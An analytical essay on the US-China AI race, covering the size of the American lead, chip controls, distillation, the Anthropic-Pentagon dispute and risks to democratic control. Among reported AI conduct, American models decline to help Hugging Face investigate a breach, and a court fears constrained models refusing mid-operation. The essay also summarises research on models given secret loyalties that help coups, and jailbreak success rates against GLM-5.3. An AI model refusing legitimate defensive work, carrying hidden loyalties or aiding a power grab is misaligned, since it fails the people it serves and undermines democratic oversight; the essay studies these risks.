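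China's latest Five-Year Plan, released in March 2026, complicates this a little by saying that the country will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". Transformer reasonably reads "explore" as cautious and uncommitted, and notes that the Chinese term for AGI is closer to "general-purpose" AI and sounds less dramatic than the English one. Still, AGI now appears in the country's main economic plan, though not in the AI+ Initiative, so official silence is no longer evidence that Beijing has no interest in it.

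The claim that China has de-emphasized AGI fits its companies less well. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI. CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, agrees that China is ahead in spreading AI through society but says the country has "by no means de-emphasized" AGI.

Chinese companies do spend much less on AI than American ones. Transformer compares the roughly $2 billion that Zhipu has raised with the $13 billion that Microsoft invested in OpenAI, but this exaggerates the gap because Zhipu is a small firm. Kyle Chan, a Brookings researcher, told a congressional committee that China is taking a different approach. He notes that Alibaba planned to spend more than $50 billion on AI, while big American technology companies were expected to invest about $650 billion in 2026 alone.

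Much of this dispute arises because "race" can mean either a government crash programme for superintelligence or companies trying to build AGI quickly. Up to the spring of 2026, the public record showed no such government programme in China. The American government had none either, and it has even allowed Nvidia to sell some advanced chips to China. Public documents could miss a secret programme, although one large enough to matter would be hard to hide. Companies in both countries are racing in the second sense, and the American ones have far more money.

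The idea of an AI race with China has been useful to American companies. Transformer reports that Altman warned American intelligence officials in 2017 of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and argued that his company would need billions in public money to compete. One official concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2024, opponents of a California bill to require safety tests warned that it would let China take the lead. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes how both American parties came to base AI policy on the race, with Democrats defending regulation partly by arguing that it could help American innovation.

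Critics fear that talk of an AI race could create a real one. Werner (2024), in *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable*, observes that Chinese leaders hear this talk too. If American companies keep saying that the loser will be permanently subjugated, Beijing may decide to do whatever it takes to catch up, or to stop the leader by force. A small piece of evidence comes from a 2025 conference in Shanghai, where a Chinese participant complained that the US AI Action Plan, which opens by declaring a race for global dominance, had made it very hard to argue for safety rules in China.

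### What the supporters reply

Supporters answer the charge of recklessness with the buffer argument, that a country far ahead has room to slow down. Aschenbrenner wrote that "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver" and proposed using part of it to work on alignment when AI began to improve itself. He also proposed an offer to rivals, which *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) quotes at length. Once it was clear that the United States would win, it would promise not to interfere in its rivals' affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence. In return, the rivals would accept limits on the spread of superintelligence. He hoped this offer would prevent last-ditch attempts at sabotage.

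Rendall and colleagues object that the plan assumes a great deal. China would have to let the United States reach superintelligence without attacking. The United States would then have to be able to intimidate China or disarm it with acceptable losses. It would also have to want to use its lead to work on safety, and Rendall and colleagues see little sign of that in the Trump administration.

A wide lead also makes the rival more desperate. Aschenbrenner would make his offer when China was weakest, and nothing would then force the United States to keep its promise. China could more easily trust an offer made earlier, while it could still refuse, though the United States would probably get less in return.

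Supporters also argue that China may race whatever the United States does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum decline to say what a country should do if it is certain of this, but they reply that nobody can be certain and that racing makes the rival more likely to race. The supporters are partly right about Chinese companies, which have their own commercial reasons to build AGI, but Beijing could restrain them if it wanted to.

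A country may race even if it believes its rival would probably hold back. Katzke and Futerman imagine an American government that sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence and a 20 percent chance that China will build one if America does not. It considers the two outcomes equally bad. That government would go ahead, knowing that it was risking human survival. But a treaty that cut the chance of a Chinese project to 5 percent would make holding back the better choice.

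The worse it would be to be left behind, the more a country needs to trust its rival before holding back. In Katzke and Futerman's version of the game, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. By the same calculation as before, a country should hold back if it sees more than an 11 percent chance that its rival will too, which is why they think imperfect inspections could be enough. But a government that regards foreign domination as the worst possible outcome might score being left behind at −20, and it would then need to be about 72 percent sure that its rival would hold back. The supporters' fear of Chinese domination is therefore a stronger reason to race than their doubts about whether China would keep an agreement.

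### Wanting to lead without racing

Opponents of a race may still care who leads. Werner believes AI is too powerful to let rivals have the advantage and does not want China to reach parity, but still wants cooperation to reduce tension. Katzke and Futerman say the United States can keep a general technological advantage without trying to be the first to build superintelligence. In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, Alvin Graylin accepts that the competition with China is real but questions whether the first to reach AGI would win a permanent advantage.

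Someone who opposes racing could still support strong security for model weights, since theft helps a rival without making anyone safer. They would also accept safety rules that slow American developers somewhat, which a supporter of racing would resist.

It is harder to say whether export controls count as racing. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) mentions analysts who saw DeepSeek's success as a reason to slow China with such controls rather than speed up American development. A country that only slowed its rivals would not be rushing its own work, and Amodei's plan for a buffer relies on the same idea. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's definition of racing includes trying to slow rivals, and Werner warns that Beijing may see the controls as an attempt to keep China down permanently.

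Military sales raise a related problem, because the more visibly frontier models become part of the forces facing China, the harder it is to persuade Beijing that American AI is no threat to its survival. An opponent of racing could still support helping an ally protect its hospitals from hackers.

### Alternatives to a race

Critics most often propose an agreement that each side can verify. Katzke and Futerman would limit it to superintelligence, because a treaty on all military AI would probably fail. Armies and companies use much the same AI, so inspectors would have to look almost everywhere and would learn military secrets. They argue that a superintelligence project would need data centres large enough for satellites to see. Whistleblowers, outside auditors and monitoring devices on the chips could provide further evidence.

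This may be too optimistic. Satellite images can show where a data centre is, but not whether it is training a superintelligence or the next commercial model, and a company might not see much difference between the two. Katzke and Futerman also admit that control would become harder if developers could spread training over many sites or needed fewer chips. An agreement might therefore work for some years and then need replacing. Governments could start with something easier, such as common rules for safety tests.

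In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang published another proposal, a plan for mutual deterrence that they called "mutual assured AI malfunction". Each power would threaten to sabotage any rival project that came close to superintelligence, using cyberattacks if possible and missiles as a last resort. Two months earlier Wang, then head of the AI company Scale AI, had bought a full-page newspaper advertisement telling President Trump that America must win the "AI War".

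Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think that threats to attack data centres could buy time but are unsure whether they are worth the danger. If AI companies became very good at stopping hackers, governments could carry out the threats only with missiles. A government might also attack the wrong data centre because it misjudged what was inside. And researchers could go on improving algorithms without large data centres, so the threat would eventually stop working.

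Rivals could also build the most advanced AI together, or put it under an international agency. The idea resembles the American plans of 1946 for international control of atomic energy, which failed, and Rendall and colleagues expect some of the same obstacles. A project run by a group of allies would be different because it would leave China out. Werner suggests the less ambitious step of giving other countries access to frontier models on secure hardware, so that they have less reason to fear falling behind.

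The easiest option is to share safety research. No country gains if its rival loses control of an AI, so each has a reason to share methods that prevent this. During the Cold War the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. A government could share alignment methods without signing a treaty or trusting its rivals. It would have to choose carefully which methods to share, though, because one that makes an AI follow instructions more reliably also makes it more useful to an army.

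## How large the lead is and whether it can be held

The argument over racing depends on how far ahead American developers are and how long they can stay there. Anthropic wants a lead of 12 to 24 months. Most independent estimates from 2026 put the actual lead at four to nine months.

### Months between comparable scores

Testers measure the gap in months by giving American and Chinese models the same tasks, then looking up when an American model first did as well as the best Chinese one. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many tests into one capabilities index, calculates that Chinese models have trailed by 4 to 14 months since 2023.

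The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) did its own testing of DeepSeek V4 Pro in April. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) followed in July. Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI, is a Beijing company whose models anyone can download. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) compared open and closed models on hacking tasks in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* Barry did the same for Epoch AI in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

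| Tester | What it compared | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best Chinese and American models, average since 2023 | 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight and closed models, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, five subjects | 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, overall | 6 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, cyber only | 4 months |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, cyber only | 4 to 7 months |
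| Barry | GLM-5.3, cyber only | 6 to 7 months |

CAISI estimates a model's chance of solving a task from the gap between the model's ability and the task's difficulty. When the two are equal, the model succeeds half the time. CAISI gave OpenAI's GPT-5.5 an ability score of 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro a score of 800, which means GPT-5.5 would solve about 93 percent of the tasks that DeepSeek's model has an even chance of solving.

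The same model looks only two months behind in DeepSeek's own results. The estimates differ mostly because they use different tests. On one public mathematics exam, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 97 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 100. On PortBench, a private test in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78. Developers can tune a model to do well on public tests, and an exam on which both models score near 100 percent can't show how far apart they are.

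CAISI chose its tests before it saw the results, which is reassuring, but it is part of a government with a stake in the answer. When CAISI's first DeepSeek evaluation came out, its parent agency, NIST, quoted the commerce secretary as saying that "American AI dominates". The British and Epoch AI figures are therefore a useful check, and they are close to CAISI's.

The same gap in scores can also convert to different numbers of months. Epoch AI puts the gap between open and closed models at four months, which corresponds to eight points on its index. It also finds that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that pace eight points would take almost seven months. Epoch likens the eight-point gap to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released about eight months apart.

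The blogger scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, explains why such figures differ. Companies release models at irregular intervals, so a Chinese model rarely has exactly the same score as an American one. Comparing it with the American model that scores just above it makes the gap look too short, and comparing it with the one just below makes the gap look too long. A tester can also fit smooth lines through both countries' results, as CAISI does.

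Percentages are even less informative, because a gap of a few percent can be trivial or can include all the hardest tasks in the test. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance* (2026) reports that Stanford's AI Index put the gap at 2.7 percent. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 6 percent in June, down from 9 percent in May. In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, put it at around 3 percent.

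By December the trend seemed to have reversed. Huxiu's *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026), an article in a Chinese business outlet, reports that no Chinese model remained in the top ten of Artificial Analysis, an independent tester. The best Chinese model, MiniMax-M4, scored 47, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65. In January the gap had been only four points. Some of the change is due to a new version of the index, which gives more weight to private questions and long, complex tasks. But the best American score had also risen by seven points in little more than a month, while the best Chinese score had risen by one.

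### Chips and customers

Anthropic's hope for a longer lead rests mainly on compute. It cites an analysis of Huawei's and Nvidia's product roadmaps, which found that Huawei's output, measured in total processing performance (the raw speed of chips), would be 4 percent of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. It also cites a study estimating that America could have roughly 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector.

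The roadmap analysis compares what two companies plan to make. It leaves out other Chinese chipmakers, any Nvidia chips that Chinese companies obtain, and Google's and Amazon's own chips. Comparing raw speed may also overstate Huawei's position, because China cannot yet mass-produce the fast memory that such chips need. The elevenfold estimate compares what the two countries could use, but it assumes that the United States tightens its restrictions.

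Chinese developers are only about half a year behind, which is surprising if they have a tenth of the compute or less. Anthropic argues that they keep up by evading the chip controls and copying American models, and that stopping both would make the lead much longer. But extra compute may bring diminishing gains, and Chinese engineers may be good at working with less. Bloomberg Intelligence describes the Chinese companies' approach as leaner and more efficient. If either explains part of the small gap, tighter controls would add less to the lead than Anthropic expects.

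The American position looks weaker on a third measure, adoption. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that Chinese open-weight models are already widely used across the American economy, and that no American open-weight model competes at their price and performance. Williams (2026), in *China’s Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership*, warns that the American bet on frontier models could be losing ground to these cheaper models. Anthropic replies that large companies still adopt closed frontier models more than Chinese open ones.

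Much of the appeal of Chinese models is their low price, though that advantage may be disappearing. In UK AISI's tests, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task, against $15.17 for the Anthropic model it roughly matched. Huxiu reports that by December, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol cost $1.01 per task on the Artificial Analysis index, while the newer GLM-5.4 cost $5.08 and scored 15 points lower. The two sets of tasks differ, but a cheaper and better American model would remove one of the main reasons for choosing a Chinese one.

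### Smuggled and rented chips

American export controls limit the sale of advanced chips to China, but Chinese developers have found ways around them. Federal prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. Anthropic cites US government and media reports that DeepSeek trained its latest model on banned American chips.

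Renting American chips is easier than smuggling them. According to a Financial Times report that Anthropic cites, Alibaba and ByteDance train their flagship models on American chips in Southeast Asian data centres, which current controls do not cover. The House of Representatives passed a bill to close this gap by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026, but the Senate had not passed it by May.

These cases show that evasion happens on a large scale, but not how much of China's AI compute comes from it. Statements by Chinese executives are good evidence that chips are a real constraint. An executive at a large cloud company called the effect of American chip supplies "huge, really huge" and dismissed the idea that importing the chips would slow China's own chip industry.

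Some critics worry that the controls will push China to develop its own chips sooner. Anthropic answers that China launched its big chip programmes years before the controls and still lags badly. That shows Beijing wanted its own chips anyway, but the controls could have made Chinese companies more willing to buy domestic chips.

Chip controls and a crackdown on distillation could leave Chinese models up to nine months behind, according to a November forecast in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026). This gives some idea of what stricter enforcement might achieve, but even a nine-month lead is three months short of the smallest Anthropic wants.

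### Distillation

In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. Two months later, the House Homeland Security Committee concluded that much of China's apparent progress rests on abilities extracted from American models.

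How much distillation has narrowed the gap is still disputed. In *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (November 2026), Reuters quotes an unnamed American official as saying that Washington considers it the main reason. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Chinese officials reportedly defended it as a standard technique, and companies do commonly distil their own models to make cheaper versions.

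*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026, did not achieve the most serious kind of break-in on any of 41 software flaws, while the best American models did so on an average of 20. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain this weakness. That is plausible because American companies try to stop ordinary customers from using their models to attack software, so a company copying those models would have few answers of this kind to train on.

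This explanation fits Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, less well. Anthropic gave only selected partners access to Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that is very good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Within months, GLM-5.3 could also build complete attacks on its own. Z.ai may have learned something from other American models, but it could hardly have collected thousands of Mythos conversations to copy this ability from. Chinese developers' own research must account for part of their progress.

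A company that only copies through distillation can stay close behind the leader but cannot overtake it. If Washington's account is right, stopping distillation would lengthen the American lead considerably, but China would also be less likely to take the lead while it depended on copying.

### Falling costs

A new AI ability gets cheaper even without smuggling or copying. Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given test score has been falling about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a task that costs $1,000 today would cost about $77 in a year and $6 in two. Some costs have fallen much faster. Scoring 75 percent on a PhD-level science test cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025, and less than 18 months later it cost 0.04 cents.

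This rate gives a rough idea of how long a compute advantage could keep an ability exclusive. Suppose using a new ability on a national scale takes all of America's compute, and China has one eleventh as much. China can use it on the same scale once the compute required has fallen 11-fold, which takes log 11 ÷ log 13 = 0.93 years, or about 11 months. With the 25-to-1 ratio implied by Huawei's 4 percent, it would take 15 months, and with the 50-to-1 ratio for 2027, about 18 months.

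These figures are close to Anthropic's target, but they tend to overstate the lead because most abilities need only a small share of a country's chips, and China's supply will grow in the meantime. On the other hand, Epoch AI measures the cost of using models, not of training them, and a cheaper American model does not help a Chinese laboratory that cannot learn how it works. A compute lead therefore seems better at limiting how widely China can use a new ability than at keeping China from having it.

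Mythos Preview shows how short the exclusive period can be. Anthropic announced it in April 2026 as the first model able to build sophisticated attacks on software from start to finish without help. NIST dates the release of GLM-5.3 to 14 August. Z.ai published the weights two weeks later, so anyone could download a model with a similar ability less than five months after Anthropic's announcement.

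GLM-5.3 had not fully caught up, though. Barry finds that it scored as well as closed models had six or seven months earlier, which would be before Mythos Preview. Both findings can be true, because a model may be able to build an attack and still fail much more often than the leading model.

### Whether a lead compounds

Supporters of a democratic lead expect AI-assisted research to outweigh all three of these pressures and make the lead compound.

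The best evidence for this comes from METR, an independent evaluator that had access to Anthropic's internal data. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It thought AI's help with research had probably caused most of the speed-up. Outsiders cannot check the estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

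Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported in October 2026 that AI wrote most of the company's production code but that its overall progress had not sped up significantly, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. But a month later, the Google DeepMind executive Koray Kavukcuoglu called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains. Writing code faster may not speed up research much if researchers spend most of their time waiting for experiments or deciding which ones to run.

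To see the effect of a lasting difference in speed, suppose China starts eight index points behind and gains 14 points a year, while American progress doubles from 14 points a year to 28. After a year the gap is 22 points. The usual measure of the lead is how long ago the United States was at China's current level, which would now be about nine months, little more than two months longer than at the start. But China would need 19 months at its own pace to reach the current American level.

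Anthropic's good scenario for 2028 uses this second, forward-looking kind of lead, since China matches that year's breakthrough only in 2029 or 2030. The independent estimates are backward-looking, so a compounding lead could reach Anthropic's target while most published measures still show a lead of less than a year.

The example assumes that Chinese research does not speed up too. But Chinese developers also have capable models, and Anthropic says they use American ones for their research. Huxiu describes a widening gap, which is consistent with the early stage of a compounding lead, and connects it to AI-assisted research. However, the article covers little more than a month, during which American companies happened to release many new models.

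### Safety practice in the two countries

The safety case for a longer lead depends on American developers being more careful than Chinese ones. The evidence for this is fairly strong. None of the 13 leading Chinese laboratories that Anthropic counted had published tests of whether their models could help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. But some of the evidence is already old. The DeepSeek model that did so much worse than American ones in the jailbreak test dates from 2025.

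More recent Chinese models do better on some safety tests. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious hacking requests, even when testers used public jailbreaks. It also answered fewer sensitive biology questions than other Chinese models, though still many more than American ones. But when CAISI gave it ten tasks that involved building a working attack, without describing them as malicious, it never refused.

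Z.ai took more care with GLM-5.3, holding back the weights for two weeks for safety work and adding systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model. Baptista and Chen quote one view that Chinese practices for managing the risks of open models "are becoming more sophisticated". But *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of attempts, while the same techniques failed against Claude. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but CAISI's results for the previous model are consistent with this finding.

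Much of the difference comes from how the companies release their models. CAISI tested American models with their developers' filters in place, but it downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran the model on CAISI's own servers, without any filters Z.ai might use on its own service. This fairly tests what an attacker can do with an open model, but it is weaker evidence of how carefully Z.ai runs its own product. An American company would lose the same protections if it published its model's weights.

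Strict safeguards can also hinder defenders. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the AI company Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate a breach involving OpenAI's models after American models declined to help.

### Whether American developers use the time

The limited release of Mythos Preview is the clearest case of an American company using its lead for safety. Anthropic gave it to trusted defenders first, and they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software before attackers had anything similar. UK AISI researchers argue that the gap matters because it gives defenders time to prepare. That time is short, though, because once a flaw is found, someone has to write a fix and thousands of organisations have to install it.

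Anthropic delayed wider access to Mythos Preview, but that did not slow American AI development. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 appeared in the same month and made a comparable jump in hacking ability. On Epoch AI's index, the frontier kept rising at a steady 14 points a year, with no sign of a deliberate slowdown. By December, American companies were releasing better models so quickly that they pushed every Chinese model out of the top ten.

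American developers could reply, perhaps correctly, that a lead of four to nine months is too short for them to slow down, and that they would do so if they had two years. But the record so far suggests that they respond more to each other than to China. When Anthropic held back Mythos Preview, its nearest competitor was another American company.

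## Whether an American lead is a lead for democracies

Three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, made the strongest models of 2026. Allied countries also have developers, such as Mistral in France, but none is near the frontier. In practice, then, a democratic lead means that a few companies under one government are ahead.

Supporters of a democratic lead in AI argue that courts, legislatures and voters limit what an elected government can do with the technology, and that allies could share the benefits. That argument applies to the American lead only if those limits hold in the United States and allies can get American models and count on keeping access to them.

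### Anthropic against the Department of War

American agencies have used Claude since 2024, and the Department of War gave Anthropic a top-secret security clearance when the company's terms already included both of its limits. The dispute began when the department decided to accept no such limits from any supplier. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California, Hegseth ordered on 9 January 2026 that every contract for AI services must allow "any lawful use". On 24 February he met Amodei and called Claude's capabilities "exquisite" and Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said other vendors had never raised such concerns and would never hold "any veto power" over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree.

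Amodei refused a day before the deadline, in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026). He supported using AI for lawful foreign intelligence but not for mass surveillance at home. The government can already buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and AI could assemble them into a complete picture of anyone's life. His objection to fully autonomous weapons was less absolute. He thought they might prove critical to national defence once models became reliable enough, and he noted that the department had not accepted his offer to help improve the weapons.

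On the afternoon of 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that he was designating the company a supply chain risk and that no military contractor could do any business with it. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* that the law let him restrict only the use of Claude in the department's own contracts. The District Court later agreed that he had exceeded his authority.

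Hegseth made the designation formal on 3 March. The next morning Emil Michael, the under secretary whose memo had described Anthropic as an unacceptable threat, wrote "I think we are very close here" in a message to Amodei about their latest contract draft.

Hegseth had used two different laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts, and the courts reached opposite results.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
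|---|---|---|
| Who must pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Court | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit, an appeals court |
| Ruling | Unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Lawful, by 2 votes to 1, 25 September 2026 |
| Why the government acted | To punish Anthropic for criticising it | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |

The courts split largely because the two laws are worded differently. The California court read the law before it as covering saboteurs and found nothing to suggest Anthropic was one. The appeals court held that the other law requires no bad motive. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority as saying the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The majority said it had "no quarrel" with the California court's reading of the narrower law.

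The two courts disagreed about whether officials excluded Anthropic because of its speech. The California judge, Rita Lin, concluded that officials wanted to make an example of a critic. The appeals court accepted that the Constitution protects Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety but found that the advocacy had not caused the exclusion.

The courts also gave different weight to the company's lack of a back door. The appeals court reasoned that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and that the department cannot keep using old models "trapped in amber". This is a better argument than the department's original claim about a remote switch, but it would apply equally to OpenAI or Google, which also train their own models. Anthropic differed from them because it had announced limits it meant to keep.

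Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists the case as still open in mid-November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to take up the case, because the court has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. The second designation remains in force until then.

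The Pentagon has meanwhile removed Claude. In March it gave its units 180 days to do so, but *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) shows that it was still moving classified work off Claude in September. *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026) cites a BBC report of 5 October that the department had stopped using Anthropic's products. It had missed its end-of-August target because so many systems contained Claude, including Palantir's Maven Smart System, which used it to sort and analyse intelligence. OpenAI, Google and xAI have taken over much of the work.

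### Who decides what an army may do

The government argues that officials whom voters can remove should decide how the country fights. Thayer (2026) makes this argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* for the America First Policy Institute, which filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the appeals court. He accepts that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but argues that it can't keep "a private veto over lawful operations" once it is embedded in military systems. In his view, a supplier that can withhold a critical technology or set conditions on its use creates a risk even if it never intends sabotage.

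Two episodes made this worry concrete. Michael said that in a December 2025 meeting Anthropic's leaders had offered exceptions to their limits, but that the department would have to call the company in real time to ask for one. No commander would want to do that in the middle of an operation. Then an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor about the use of Claude in a military operation, which press reports in the court record identified as the 3 January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic called the episode a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the department before the designation that the company did not object to how the department had used Claude.

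Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority on the "deeply sobering prospect" of constrained models shutting down and causing operations to fail. That is a real danger with a model trained to refuse military requests, but the concern fits this dispute poorly because Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing its limits.

Anthropic also agrees with part of the government's case. Amodei wrote that the department makes military decisions and may choose contractors who share its vision, and he offered to help it switch suppliers. A company that refuses to sell a service for a certain use doesn't veto that use if the customer can buy from someone else, as the Pentagon then did. Thayer's argument would be stronger if Anthropic had been the only possible supplier.

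The democratic argument for leaving the decision to officials is also weaker for surveillance than for weapons. Voters can eventually judge a war by its results, but mass surveillance happens in secret and targets the voters themselves, including those who might want to remove the officials in charge. On autonomous weapons, the department knows far more about combat than Anthropic does, but Anthropic knows more about how often its model makes mistakes. A legislature could settle both questions better than a contract could, and Amodei's complaint about purchased data amounts to saying that the law has not caught up.

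Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented in the appeals court, was more worried about the company that replaces Anthropic. She warned that it would have to "agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat". Employees of OpenAI and Google evidently shared some of this concern, since they filed a brief for Anthropic in their personal capacities. Anthropic says the designation cost it billions of dollars in business, and a smaller company might not survive a similar designation.

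The record therefore gives some support to both sides of the argument about democratic leadership. Anthropic could sue its own government and win in one court within six months, which no Chinese developer could expect to do. But the president tried to exclude Anthropic from all government work because he disliked two limits it had set on the use of Claude, and the Pentagon's part of that exclusion is still in force. Those limits stopped applying at the Pentagon when it removed Claude from its systems. Any remaining protection depends on the law and on the contracts of the companies that replaced Anthropic.

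### Seizing power from inside

Anthropic's surveillance limit reflects a fear that AI could make it easier for a leader to escape democratic control altogether. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examine this possibility in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a paper from the research organisation Forethought. Like Amodei's argument about repression, theirs starts from the premise that a ruler needs many people to cooperate. Coups often fail because soldiers or civil servants refuse to do so.

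The paper describes three ways AI could remove this obstacle. A head of government could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey him personally. Someone with access to training could give a model a secret loyalty, which it might pass on to the models it helps to build. Or a few people could have exclusive use of the best AI and set huge numbers of copies to work on strategy, hacking and persuasion, while everyone else had nothing comparable.

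Company executives could exploit the last two at least as easily as politicians could. This gives some general support to the Pentagon's distrust of its suppliers, though the department had no evidence of a hidden loyalty in Claude. Outside audits of training would address the fear of hidden loyalties more directly than a contract clause about lawful use, because the clause wouldn't stop a model from acting on one.

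A clause permitting "all lawful uses" also gives little protection against a coup by officials. In ordinary times it ties the military to laws that courts can enforce. But a leader who is trying to stay in power illegally will usually have lawyers who call his orders lawful, and an AI system that accepts their opinion will carry out orders that a human officer might refuse. Davidson and his co-authors want developers to train models to refuse to help with coups, and want several independent bodies to have access to the most capable systems.

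This forecast rests on scenarios and the history of ordinary coups. Nobody has yet taken over a country this way, and present models may be too unreliable to replace a police force or an army. The argument still bears on how large a lead should be and how widely it should be shared. The danger at home comes from a gap between those who control the best AI and everyone else in the same country, including Congress and the courts. A two-year American lead over China would be much less dangerous if several companies, public bodies and allied governments shared it than if one secret project held it.

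Sharing the weights increases the risk of theft, because each additional copy could be stolen. Hosted access avoids most of that risk, but it leaves a legislature's auditors or an allied government dependent on whoever runs the servers.

### Access for allies

Allied governments have so far had access to the best American models on terms that Washington can change overnight. The June 2026 order that led Anthropic to cut off all its customers was aimed at foreign nationals, whether Canadian, Japanese or Chinese. Access later resumed, but allies had learned that they could lose a model even when the American government was friendly and the supplier was willing to provide it.

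In the same month, Amodei proposed that democracies share their lead through a coalition. Anthropic could not have kept a promise to share that lead by itself, because it had to obey the order. An American company that says it wants to arm democracies is describing its own intentions, and an ally also needs to know what the US government will allow, and for how long.

American suppliers have since moved closer to allied defence institutions. OpenAI reached an agreement with NATO in November, five months after the order, and Google has offered to install Gemini in customers' own data centres, which would protect them from a sudden loss of service. These steps are significant, but NATO's institutions are only a small part of the alliance's armed forces, and a model for defending networks is one of the easiest capabilities to share.

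There can be good reasons to make even close allies wait for access. A short delay while defenders repair their software, as with Mythos Preview, is consistent with democratic leadership. A rule that restricts access by nationality alone is harder to defend on these grounds, because it treats a British hospital's security team as a greater danger than an American company with worse security.

### What happened to Starlink in Ukraine

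Ukraine's forces depend on an American company, SpaceX, for satellite internet in wartime. They use its Starlink network and Starshield, the version built for governments and the military. Drones use the connection for guidance.

On 14 October 2026, Starshield terminals on fast-moving drones stopped working over Ukraine. In a Reuters account carried by The Straits Times, *Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House* (2026), Ukrainian officials said that the restriction complicated strikes on Russian forces and slowed the interceptor drones that shoot down incoming Russian drones. A day later the terminals worked in motion again, but only at up to 160 kilometres an hour.

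Two American officials and one Western official told Reuters that the order to slow the service came from inside the White House, but did not say who gave it. A senior US official denied that the president had made any such request. Meduza's *Ukrainian troops lost Starlink access for a day* (2026) sets out the competing statements. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, said that the US government owns and controls Starshield and that any limits are up to the military and ultimately the president. An unnamed White House official said that the administration had nothing to do with the disruption. h.ua's *White House ordered limits on SpaceX Starshield for Ukraine, sources say* (2026) reports that the White House called it a "technical malfunction". Senator Thom Tillis, a Republican, said he would ask the Pentagon's inspector general to investigate.

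The timing makes a deliberate order plausible. Trump blamed Ukraine's attacks on Russian oil refineries for high energy prices before the midterm elections, and he had been pressing Ukraine to stop them. American officials had also privately threatened to stop sharing intelligence about Russian missile launches. But the three officials spoke anonymously, and the public evidence does not establish who decided what.

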